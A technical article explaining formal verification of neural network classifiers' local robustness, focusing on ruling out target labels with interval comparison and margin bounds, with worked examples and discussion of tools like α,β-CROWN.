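# Speeding up formal verification of neural network classifiers by ruling out output labels

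## What a robustness verifier must prove, and why the number of labels matters

Researchers use formal verification to try to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tested. Much of this work concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, and local robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave its label unchanged. A proof for a single input can take hours. Part of that time depends on the number of labels, because the proof must rule out every wrong label the network might switch to. Label pruning reduces this part by using fast calculations to rule out as many wrong labels as possible, leaving only the rest to a slower solver called the back-end verifier.

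Testing cannot replace such proofs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out that several published defences against manipulated inputs withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against new ones. They used a verifier to check a network that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, 4.38% of the test images had a version that the network misclassified, and the verifier proved that the rest had none.

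### Robustness around one input

A classifier with K labels takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score per label, f_1(x), …, f_K(x). These scores are called outputs, or logits, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest output. Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Softmax preserves their order, so a verifier can ignore it and compare the outputs directly.

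Let y be the original label, the one the network gives the unperturbed input x. (Researchers set aside beforehand the inputs that the network misclassifies, since there is little point in proving that a wrong answer is stable.) The perturbation region contains every input within distance ε of x in each coordinate:

B(x, ε) = { z : |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

For an image, this lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. Tjeng and colleagues also cut away the part of the region that contains no valid image, such as pixels darker than black. The network is robust at x if

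f_y(z) > f_j(z) for every z in B(x, ε) and every label j ≠ y.

An input z in the region that breaks one of these inequalities is an adversarial example. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts a tie between labels as a failure, as the strict inequality above does. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) instead assigns a tied input to the label with the smallest index. The strict inequality is more cautious, because a network that satisfies it is robust under both conventions.

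A verdict holds for one input and one ε. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied their solver to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five steering advisories. (ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities are reversed, but nothing else changes.) At one input, the solver found an adversarial example for ε = 0.05 and proved that none exists for ε = 0.025. At another input, it proved the network robust for all five values of ε they tried, taking 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and about four hours for ε = 0.1.

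### One problem for each target label

A target label is any label other than y, so there are K − 1 of them. Wan and colleagues call a network j-robust if f_y(z) > f_j(z) for every z in the region, with the target label j held fixed. A network is robust exactly when it is j-robust for each of the K − 1 target labels. The proof takes two lines:

1. Robustness means that for every z in B(x, ε), and for every j ≠ y, f_y(z) > f_j(z).
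2. The two "for every" conditions can change places: for every j ≠ y, and for every z in B(x, ε), f_y(z) > f_j(z), which is j-robustness for each target label.

Wan and colleagues call the result straightforward, though they knew of no earlier statement of it. It lets a verifier treat the K − 1 problems separately. The verifier can settle one with a crude estimate and another with hours of search, and the answers still combine into a proof of robustness. It never has to compare two target labels with each other. A proof must cover all K − 1 labels, but one adversarial example against any of them is enough to disprove robustness.

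### Soundness, completeness and worst-case difficulty

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust case robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape. If every point in the larger set satisfies the inequalities, the network is robust. If some point violates one, that point may not correspond to any real input, so the verifier has to return "unknown". A complete verifier can also leave cases undecided when it reaches a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues note, but its users can settle more of them by waiting longer.

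The field's annual competition scores a wrong answer far below a missing one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for an incorrect result. Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because they were faster, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors were not a guarantee.

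Complete verification takes a lot of computation because there can be so many cases to check. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged (the active phase) and turns negative ones into 0 (the inactive phase). Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, can decide whether some input in the region scores higher for label j than for label y. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of phases.

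No algorithm is likely to verify every network quickly. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies others. NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. To make their argument, they translated logical formulas into networks. For a clause of three statements with truth values q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up these expressions for all clauses can output the number of clauses only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof, including a missing limit on the size of the numbers an input may need.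 They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

These results concern finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is coNP-hard even for two layers and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. The difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights either. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all the resulting networks.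 The theorem is about worst-case networks and does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

This hardness does not require many labels. Soltanalian's basic construction, before noise is added, has one output g, and the problem is to decide whether g exceeds a threshold τ anywhere in the unit box. The box is the perturbation region with ε = 1/2 around its centre, and g is below τ at the centre. Adding a second output that always equals τ turns this into a local robustness problem with K = 2 and a single target label. Pruning labels can therefore reduce the number of such problems the solver faces, but it cannot make verification easy in general, because a single remaining label may be as hard to check as the theory allows.

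### How verifiers compute certified bounds

Practical verifiers avoid most of the 2^n combinations by computing certified bounds, which are numbers l and u that a quantity provably stays between over the whole perturbation region. They compute these bounds for the neurons layer by layer and finally for the K outputs. A ReLU is always active if its input has l ≥ 0 and always inactive if its input has u ≤ 0. Only ReLUs with l < 0 < u are unstable and may need a case split. In their ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, bounds alone determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

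Interval arithmetic is the way to get such bounds that requires the least computation. The sum of [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] is [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂], and the first minus the second is [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂]. Multiplying an interval by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. ReLU replaces a negative end with 0. The bounds are always valid, but they can be very loose because the method treats neurons as independent even though they depend on the same inputs.

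A small network from Wan and colleagues shows how interval arithmetic can lose precision. It has two inputs, a between 1 and 3 and b between 2 and 4. Two hidden neurons compute 2a + b and a + 2b, and the output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts 2a + b in [4, 10] and a + 2b in [5, 11]. Both intervals are exact, and since both are positive, the ReLUs change nothing. The output interval is then [5 − 10, 11 − 4] = [−5, 7]. But the output can never be −5, because the first neuron would have to equal 10, which requires a = 3 and b = 4, while the second equaled 5, which requires a = 1 and b = 2.

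Symbolic intervals avoid the mistake by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs through the network and substituting numbers only at the end. The output is (a + 2b) − (2a + b) = b − a, which lies in [2 − 3, 4 − 1] = [−1, 3] for the given ranges. This is the exact range, and it is a third as wide as [−5, 7].

| Method | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [4, 10] | [5, 11] | [−5, 7] |
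| Symbolic intervals | 2a + b | a + 2b | b − a, in [−1, 3] |

The example is a favourable one, because both ReLUs are always active and the network is linear on the whole region. An unstable ReLU bends inside its interval, and no single linear formula describes it. Verifiers then use a linear relaxation, which encloses the bent curve between two straight lines. For s between l and u, with l < 0 < u,

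αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The gap between the line and the curve is widest at s = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For a neuron with the interval [−1, 13], from another example by Wan and colleagues, the gap is 13/14, or about 0.93. For [−7, 7], which has the same width, it is 3.5. Among intervals of equal width, one centered on zero therefore gives the largest error, and that error passes on to every later layer. A larger ε widens the intervals and tends to make more ReLUs unstable, which is one reason bounds that work well for small perturbations become useless for large ones.

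Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives valid bounds, but some values give tighter bounds than others. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, tightens its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, typically by fixing the phase of an unstable ReLU, and computes new bounds for each case. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

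Solving a linear program for each neuron can also give tighter bounds, but it takes much more computation. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only where a tighter bound could still help, for instance where the phase of a ReLU is undecided. On one digit classifier, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image.

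### Where the number of labels enters the cost

A verifier can put the robustness question to its solver in two ways. It can ask K − 1 separate questions, one per target label: is there a z in the region with f_j(z) ≥ f_y(z)? Or it can ask a single question about the strongest competitor, as Tjeng and colleagues do: is there a z in the region with

f_y(z) < max { f_j(z) : j ≠ y } ?

Their inequality allows ties. The competition also uses a single question. According to Ladner and colleagues, its robustness specifications describe a counterexample as an input for which the network predicts any of the other classes, and a tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists.

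Even when the questions are merged into one, the solver still has to consider which of the K − 1 outputs is largest, as well as the phases of the ReLUs. A verifier that enumerated all cases would have to solve up to (K − 1) · 2^n linear programs with either form. The number of labels is therefore only a linear factor next to an exponential one, and on a small network with ten labels it may hardly matter whether the solver handles nine targets or three. This count does not cover how real solvers encode the two forms or which form runs faster.

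The factor grows with the number of classes in the dataset, though. Handwritten digits give 9 target labels, the image collection CIFAR-100 gives 99, and Tiny ImageNet gives 199. The 2026 competition allotted 5.6 hours to 200 CIFAR-100 instances and the same to 200 Tiny ImageNet instances, or about 100 seconds per instance. A tool that checked each target label separately and divided this time evenly among them would have about one second per label on CIFAR-100 and half a second on Tiny ImageNet.

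A verifier can compute bounds on the hidden neurons once and use them for all K − 1 target labels, because these bounds depend only on the network and the region. The same pass also bounds the K outputs with almost no extra computation. If the output bounds already show that a target label's output stays below the original label's throughout the region, the solver can skip that label. This label pruning leaves the network unchanged, unlike network pruning, which removes weights or neurons. For example, Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, set the smallest weights to zero and retrained the network before verifying it.

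## Ruling out a label by comparing output intervals

Let [l_j, u_j] be the interval that the certified bounds give for output j. A target label needs no further work if its whole interval lies below the original label's interval or below another target's. Both tests take almost no time because they only compare bounds the verifier already has. But they prove different things, and treating them as equivalent can lead to a wrong conclusion about a particular label.

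### Rule A: comparing a target with the original label

**Rule A.** Drop target label j if u_j < l_y.

The proof is one chain of inequalities. For every z in the region,

f_j(z) ≤ u_j < l_y ≤ f_y(z).

Output j therefore stays below output y throughout the region, which is what the back-end verifier would otherwise have had to prove.

If Rule A removes all K − 1 targets, the network is robust and the back-end verifier does not need to run. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an image of a handwritten 7. At ε = 3, in the paper's units, the intervals ruled out all nine other digits. Three of the nine remained at ε = 5, and seven remained at ε = 7.

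A failed test does not establish whether the network can output the target label, because the bounds may be loose, or the target's high values may occur at different inputs from the original label's low values.

### Rule B: comparing two targets

**Rule B.** Drop target label j if u_j ≤ l_k for another target label k that stays on the list.

Here f_j(z) ≤ u_j ≤ l_k ≤ f_k(z), so label k scores at least as high as label j everywhere in the region. This comparison does not involve the original label y. Suppose output y lies in [4, 24], output j in [−4, 8] and output k in [9, 14]. Rule B drops j because 8 ≤ 9, whereas Rule A keeps it because 8 is not below 4. At some input, outputs y, j and k might be 6, 7 and 10, so label j would outscore the original label even though Rule B dropped it.

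Ruling out label j does not change the verifier's answer about robustness. Whenever f_j(z) ≥ f_y(z), f_k(z) ≥ f_y(z) also holds, so every adversarial example against j is also one against k. If the back-end verifier proves that output k always stays below output y, then output j always stays below y too.

If label k also lies below a third target m, then u_j ≤ l_k ≤ u_k ≤ l_m, so comparing j with m is enough to drop j. A verifier can therefore apply Rule B in one pass by finding the target with the largest lower bound, keeping it, and dropping every other target whose upper bound does not exceed that lower bound. Because one target always remains, Rule B can shorten the list to a single label but cannot prove robustness by itself.

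Rule B can remove a label that Rule A keeps only if some target's lower bound is at least as high as the original label's. Otherwise u_j ≤ l_k < l_y, and Rule A already removes j. Rule B is therefore redundant in a small region where the original label's output stays well above the others.

### An example with four labels

Guo and colleagues give a small network that shows both rules at work. It has three inputs, a in [2, 4], b in [0, 3] and c in [1, 6]. One of its three hidden neurons receives an input between −14 and −2, so it always outputs 0. The other two compute p = ReLU(a − 2b) and q = ReLU(a + c), and the four outputs are

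f_1 = p + 2q, f_2 = p − q, f_3 = p + q, f_4 = 2p.

Since a + c lies in [3, 10], q is always active and equals a + c. The neuron p is unstable, because a − 2b lies in [−4, 4]. A linear relaxation with α = 1/2 encloses it between two formulas:

a/2 − b ≤ p ≤ a/2 − b + 2.

Substituting these formulas into the outputs gives a lower and an upper formula for each label. The lower formula for label 1 is smallest at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, where it equals 5 − 3 + 2 = 4. The upper formula is largest at a = 4, b = 0 and c = 6, where it equals 10 + 12 + 2 = 24.

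| Label | Lower formula | Upper formula | Certified interval | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5a/2 − b + 2c | lower formula + 2 | [4, 24] | [6, 24] |
| 2 | −a/2 − b − c | lower formula + 2 | [−11, 0] | [−10, −1] |
| 3 | 3a/2 − b + c | lower formula + 2 | [1, 14] | [3, 14] |
| 4 | a − 2b | lower formula + 4 | [−4, 8] | [0, 8] |

The original label for this network is label 1, not label 3 as the paper assumes. At the centre of the region (a = 3, b = 1.5, c = 3.5), the outputs are 13, −6.5, 6.5 and 0, so label 1 has the largest output. Label 3 cannot be the original label for any input in the region, because f_1 − f_3 = q and q is at least 3, so f_1 is always larger than f_3.

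Rule A removes only label 2, because its upper bound of 0 is below l_1 = 4, while labels 3 and 4 have upper bounds of 14 and 8. Rule B uses the largest lower bound among the targets, which is label 3's lower bound of 1. It also removes only label 2, since label 4's upper bound of 8 is above 1. The back-end verifier then checks labels 3 and 4.

Tighter bounds on the individual outputs would not have ruled out label 3 or 4. Even with the exact ranges in the last column, their upper bounds are 14 and 8, both above label 1's lower bound of 6. The method compares a target label's highest value with the original label's lowest value, even if no input produces both. Output 3 reaches 14 only at a = 4, b = 0 and c = 6, where output 1 is 24. Ruling out label 3 requires a bound on the difference f_1 − f_3 itself.

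### Where the rules come from

Rule B came first, as a fact about maximums. Tjeng and colleagues give their solver a single query about the largest of the target outputs, so they need an efficient way to describe a maximum of several bounded numbers. Their Proposition 1 says that max(x_1, …, x_m) does not depend on any x_i whose upper bound is at most l_max, the largest of the lower bounds. Applied to the target outputs, this is Rule B. In discussing their experiments, they describe the elimination more broadly, as removing any label whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of "some other output neuron". That neuron may belong to the original label, so the description covers Rule A too.

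The procedure also eliminates labels while it is still tightening the bounds. It keeps track of the largest lower bound found so far and uses it as a threshold. Before computing a new bound for a label, it checks whether the label's upper bound is already below the threshold. If so, it removes the label without running a slower method on it. Each improved lower bound can raise the threshold for later labels.

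Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, used a rule closely related to Rule A in their verifier Neurify. Neurify subtracts the upper-bound formula of another label from the lower-bound formula of the original label, then uses a linear solver to check whether the result can be negative anywhere in the region. If it cannot, the other label can be ruled out. Because Neurify subtracts the formulas before substituting numbers, this test is stronger than comparing the two labels' output intervals.

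Wan and colleagues used Rule A in its plain form while looking for a good order in which to check the targets. In their four-label example, label 4 is the original, and they discard label 1 because its upper bound is less than label 4's lower bound, which leaves labels 2 and 3. Guo and colleagues built the same test into label affinity, the number they use to order targets. They give any target that meets Rule A's condition an affinity of −∞ and leave it out. Both methods compare targets only with the original label, so they can miss labels that Rule B would remove.

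Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) returned to Rule B in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, for much the same reason as Tjeng and colleagues. They treat all targets in one optimization problem, with a variable β_j for each target that equals 1 if the worst adversarial example belongs to label j and 0 otherwise. They argue that if another target's lower bound is at least u_j, the worst adversarial example would not belong to label j, so they can delete β_j before the solver starts.

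Interval comparison has also been used outside neural network verification, for classifiers that give each class a range of probabilities instead of a single number and must then decide which classes remain plausible. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) describes two common criteria. Interval dominance compares the two ranges, as Rules A and B do, while maximality uses the difference between the two probabilities. Interval dominance is more cautious and generally leaves more classes, but it takes less computation. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), comparing n options by their intervals takes n lower and n upper values, whereas maximality takes n² − n lower values, one for each ordered pair. The review adds that one can run the interval comparison first and apply maximality only to the remaining options. A robustness verifier needs fewer differences,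 at most K − 1, because each one involves the original label.

In that field, interval dominance and maximality always agree when there are only two classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and a bound on one fixes a bound on the other. This result does not hold for network outputs, which have no fixed sum. In the four-label example, the intervals of labels 1 and 3 overlap from 4 to 14 even though output 1 is always at least 3 higher than output 3.

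### Two definitions of robustness against one label

The papers that check labels separately define robustness against a single label differently. For Wan and colleagues, j-robustness means that output j stays below output y. Guo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use the same term for a weaker property, that the network never predicts j in the region.

The two definitions differ in the earlier case, where the outputs are 6 for y, 7 for j and 10 for k, so the network predicts k. This input violates j-robustness as Wan and colleagues define it, because output j exceeds output y, but not as Guo and colleagues define it, because output j is not the highest. Any network that is j-robust under Wan and colleagues' definition is also j-robust under Guo and colleagues', because an output j that always stays below output y can never be the highest.

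Rule A therefore proves j-robustness under both definitions. Rule B, with the strict inequality u_j < l_k, proves only that the network never predicts j. Both definitions give the same answer for the network as a whole, except when outputs tie. If some target has a higher output than y at an input, the label with the highest output is not y, so the network misclassifies that input.

The choice does matter to someone asking about one particular label. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier can mistake a dog for a cat without much harm but must not mistake it for a car. The controller acts on the predicted label, so the useful guarantee is that the network never predicts "car", which the strict form of Rule B can provide. An engineer who wants to know whether "car" ever scores higher than "dog" needs the stronger definition, because Rule B cannot determine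 this.

The same distinction appears in MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Its documentation, *Core Operations*, describes a function that requires the output for some label in a chosen set to be at least as large as every output outside the set. If the set contains a single target, the solver has to find an input where the target's output matches or exceeds all K − 1 others, which is the question of Guo and colleagues except for ties. If the set contains every label except the original, the solver only has to find an input where some other label's output matches or exceeds the original label's, which is the ordinary robustness question.

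### Ties

Exact ties are rare in networks with real-valued outputs, but a sound verifier has to handle them. They are common in some other networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) deals with networks that score each class by counting the ones in a block of L bits, so only L + 1 scores are possible.

Whether Rule A needs a strict inequality depends on whether the definition of robustness allows a tie between a target and the original label. Wan and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so the rule must require u_j < l_y. If u_j = l_y, the two outputs could be equal for some input. Boyer and colleagues call a network robust if f_y − f_j is never negative, which allows ties, so u_j ≤ l_y is enough.

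Other papers break ties by label order. Guo and colleagues choose the tied label with the lowest index. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* chooses the one with the highest index, because a class wins if its score is at least as high as that of every lower-numbered class and strictly higher than that of every higher-numbered one. Under either convention, u_j ≤ l_y is enough to rule out a target j that loses ties against y, while the other targets require u_j < l_y.

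Ties between two targets can cause a worse error. Suppose outputs j and k are both constant at 5. Then u_j ≤ l_k and u_k ≤ l_j, and a careless program would use each label to eliminate the other. If output y falls to 4 somewhere in the region, the network is not robust, but the program has no target left to check and declares it robust. Such a circle can arise only between equal constants, because the two conditions together give

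l_j ≤ u_j ≤ l_k ≤ u_k ≤ l_j,

which forces all four numbers to be the same. This is why Rule B requires that k stay on the list.

Read literally, Proposition 1 of Tjeng and colleagues has this flaw in an even simpler form. It takes l_max over all the numbers, including x_i itself, so it would eliminate a constant equal to l_max by comparing that constant with itself. Their pseudocode avoids the problem by removing a label only if its upper bound is strictly less than l_max. The label that supplies l_max is then always kept, since its upper bound cannot be less than its own lower bound. However, this stricter test means the program sometimes keeps a redundant label. One of MIPVerify's maximum functions separately handles the case where all the values are constant and returns the largest.

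Rule B is also safer with a strict inequality when the order of the labels decides ties. Let label 2 be the original, with output 1 in [3, 5] and output 3 in [5, 7], and suppose all three outputs equal 5 at some input. If ties go to the lowest index, the network predicts label 1, so this input is an adversarial example. The non-strict rule drops label 1 because 5 ≤ 5 and leaves label 3. But label 3 loses its tie against label 2, so checking label 3 does not find this input. If the region contains no other violation, the verifier wrongly reports that the network is robust. The strict condition u_j < l_k prevents this error because it drops label 1 only if label 3 scores strictly higher everywhere in the region.

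When another target k dominates j, at least one optimal solution has β_j = 0. Boyer and colleagues state that every optimal solution does, which is slightly too strong. If outputs j and k are equal at the worst input, a solution that picks j is as good as one that picks k. The method needs only the weaker claim, because it guarantees that deleting j leaves the optimal value unchanged.

Rounding errors can make it hard to tell a tie from a narrow gap. In Neurify, Wang and colleagues round lower bounds down and upper bounds up (outward rounding). Two intervals separated by a very small gap may then appear to overlap. In that case the verifier keeps a label it could have ruled out, which wastes some time but cannot make the verdict wrong.

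### Why the surviving intervals share a point

After Rule B has removed every target it can, the intervals of the remaining targets all have at least one number in common, as Boyer and colleagues note. The largest lower bound among the survivors, call it L, is such a number. Every survivor j has l_j ≤ L, because L is the largest. It also has u_j ≥ L, since Rule B would otherwise have removed it. So L lies in every surviving interval. (This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, by which any finite collection of closed intervals that overlap in pairs has a point common to all of them.)

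If the verifier also applies Rule A, the original label's interval and those of all surviving targets share a point. A target j that survives Rule A has u_j ≥ l_y. It also has l_j ≤ f_j(x) < f_y(x) ≤ u_y, because the network predicts y at the unperturbed input x. Each surviving target's interval therefore overlaps the original label's. The targets' intervals also overlap one another, so by Helly's theorem all the intervals share a point. In the four-label example, the intervals of targets 3 and 4 overlap from 1 to 8, and all three intervals, including label 1's, overlap from 4 to 8.

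The intervals therefore allow all the remaining outputs to be equal at the same input, so comparing the same intervals again cannot rule out another label. But such an input may not exist. For example, the intervals for outputs 1, 3 and 4 all contain 5, but output 1 is at least 3 higher than output 3 on every input in the region.

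## Bounding the difference between two outputs directly

As the four-label example showed, interval comparison can keep a label that never wins, even when the intervals are exact, because it pairs output values that no single input produces together. For example, suppose the original label's output is s + 1 and a target's output is s, where s depends on the input and ranges from 0 to 100. The exact intervals, [1, 101] and [0, 100], overlap almost completely, yet the original label leads by 1 at every input.

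Any quantity that feeds into both outputs can make their intervals overlap, even when one output is always larger than the other. For example, adding the same function of the input to every output never changes the prediction, because only the order of the outputs matters, but it can widen the intervals until they all overlap.

### The margin bound

A verifier can avoid the problem by subtracting the outputs first and bounding the result. A margin bound for target label j is a number d_j such that

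f_y(z) − f_j(z) ≥ d_j for every z in the region.

If d_j > 0, output j stays below output y throughout the region, and the verifier can drop the label.

Interval comparison also yields a margin bound, namely l_y − u_j, and Rule A drops a label exactly when this number is positive. The direct bound is never weaker, as long as both come from the same relaxation. Let R be the set of all combinations of input and neuron values that the relaxation allows. It includes every combination the network can really produce, and usually many others. Let l_y be the lowest value of output y over R, u_j the highest value of output j, and d_j the lowest value of their difference. At every point r in R,

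f_y(r) − f_j(r) ≥ l_y − u_j,

because output y is at least l_y there and output j is at most u_j. This includes the point where the difference is lowest, so d_j ≥ l_y − u_j. The two are equal only if a single point of R gives output y its lowest value and output j its highest. If the outputs are s and −s, for example, subtracting first gains nothing.

The proof does not cover a verifier that uses one relaxation for the intervals and another for the margins. If the verifier computes the intervals by linear programming and the margins by interval arithmetic, the intervals may give the tighter bound for some labels. Both bounds are valid, so the verifier can keep the larger one.

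When both use the same relaxation, the margin test removes every label that Rule A removes. It does not replace Rule B, which can remove a target that overtakes the original label at some inputs. The margin test cannot remove such a target because no valid bound on its margin against the original label can be positive.

### The four-label example again

In the four-label network from Guo and colleagues, interval comparison removed label 2 and left labels 3 and 4. The outputs are p + 2q, p − q, p + q and 2p, where p = ReLU(a − 2b) is the unstable neuron and q = a + c lies between 3 and 10. Subtracting each target's output from output 1 gives

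f_1 − f_2 = 3q, f_1 − f_3 = q, f_1 − f_4 = 2q − p.

The first two differences do not contain p, so the relaxation of p cannot loosen them. Since q is at least 3, they are at least 9 and 3. For label 4 the verifier needs an upper bound on p, and the relaxation supplies p ≤ a/2 − b + 2. Therefore

2q − p ≥ 2(a + c) − (a/2 − b + 2) = 3a/2 + b + 2c − 2.

The right-hand side is lowest at a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1, where it equals 3 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 3. All three margin bounds are positive, so the network is robust on this region and the back-end verifier has nothing left to check. (The true minimum for label 4 is 4. At that input p is 2, but the relaxation allows it to be 3.)

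The table compares several ways to obtain a lower bound on each difference. A positive number rules the label out.

| Method | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the certified intervals | 4 | −10 | −4 |
| Subtract the exact output ranges | 7 | −8 | −2 |
| Subtract the bound formulas, then minimise | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the outputs, then use interval arithmetic | 9 | 3 | 2 |
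| Subtract the outputs, then use the linear relaxation | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| True minimum | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is Neurify's approach, whose bounds are looser than the fifth row's by 2 for every label. They differ by the gap between the two formulas for p, because Neurify's approach uses the lower formula in output 1 and the upper one in the target's output, even though the neuron can have only one value at a time. It still rules out all three labels. Guo and colleagues' program already has these formulas when it compares the intervals, so it could have removed labels 3 and 4 with a few extra subtractions.

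The fourth row uses only interval arithmetic, with p in [0, 4] and q in [3, 10]. For label 4 it gives 2 · 3 − 4 = 2. Almost all of the improvement in this example comes from subtracting before bounding, and very little from the relaxation. Interval arithmetic would work less well on a deeper network, because it misses any cancellation before the last hidden layer.

### What a margin costs to compute

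Current tools usually compute margins directly. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, accepts a "specification matrix" C, which it applies as an extra linear layer after the outputs, usually to turn them into margins. The row for target j has 1 in column y, −1 in column j and 0 elsewhere, so in the example the row for label 3 is (1, 0, −1, 0). Because the network's last layer is also linear, the two layers combine into one, and the subtraction happens before any bounding.

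CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, then works backwards from the margin to the input. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with the lower line of its relaxation if the neuron's weight is positive, and with the upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. The lowest value of a linear formula over a box is its value at the centre minus, for each input, the absolute value of the coefficient times half the width of that input's range. For label 4, the formula 3a/2 + b + 2c − 2 equals 11 at the centre, and the subtractions are 1.5, 1.5 and 5, so the lower bound is again 3.

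CROWN needs a separate row of coefficients in this backward pass for each bound it computes. The margin test needs K − 1 rows, one per target. Rule A needs K, one for the original label's lower bound and one for each target's upper bound, and full intervals for all outputs need 2K. So with CROWN, the margin test is stronger than Rule A and also takes slightly less computation. Output intervals take less computation only in methods that work forwards from the input and produce them as a by-product, such as interval arithmetic.

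Bounding the hidden layers usually takes far more computation than either test. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, so a verifier may need up to 9,608 bounds on hidden neurons but only 9 margins. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden neurons typically outnumber the relevant outputs by several orders of magnitude. They write that existing verifiers, for this reason, compute the hidden bounds once at the start and afterwards optimise only the bounds at the final layer. Dropping a label saves work at the final layer and in the later search, but not in the initial computation of the hidden bounds.

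Bounding the hidden neurons also takes most of the memory. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and therefore nine margins, which can account for very little of that. auto_LiRPA's CROWN-IBP mode needs less time and memory because it bounds the hidden neurons by interval arithmetic and uses CROWN only for the final quantities. With the margins as the final quantities, this is a fast first test for all the targets, although the looser bounds on the hidden neurons weaken it.

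### Separate slopes for each target

Each label takes more computation when the verifier optimises its relaxation. α-CROWN repeats the backward pass many times while it adjusts the slope α of each unstable ReLU. The default is 100 iterations, according to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN released in 2026.

The best slope for one target can be a bad one for another. Take r = ReLU(s) with s between −1 and 1, and let the original output be r + 0.3 while two targets have outputs 0 and s. The original label always leads both by at least 0.3. With the lower line r ≥ αs, the margin bounds are

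0.3 − α for the first target and α − 0.7 for the second.

The first is positive only if α < 0.3 and the second only if α > 0.7, so no single slope proves both. If each target has its own slopes, the verifier can use α = 0 to prove the first and α = 1 to prove the second.

Storing separate slopes for each target takes memory that grows with the number of targets. A network with 10,000 unstable ReLUs needs 10,000 slopes for one target and almost 2 million for the 199 targets of Tiny ImageNet. Adam, the optimiser that auto_LiRPA uses by default, also keeps two running averages for every slope. The backward pass also needs one row of coefficients per target in every layer. MathWorks lists a setting, off by default, that makes α-CROWN share some of its slopes, which it says saves memory but loosens the bounds.

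Sharing slopes between targets would also make it harder to choose an objective. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes the default objective as the sum of the bounds. If every target has its own slopes, each slope affects only one term, so improving the sum improves the individual margins. With one shared slope in the example above, the sum is −0.4 for every α, so it gives no basis for choosing α. Targets with positive margins also remain in the sum, so a shared slope may increase one of those margins while worsening one that is not yet positive. Removing proved labels before the optimisation prevents this and saves the memory their slopes would use.

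### Dropping labels in stages

A verifier can apply the fastest test to every target label, drop the labels that test rules out, and apply a slower test to the rest.

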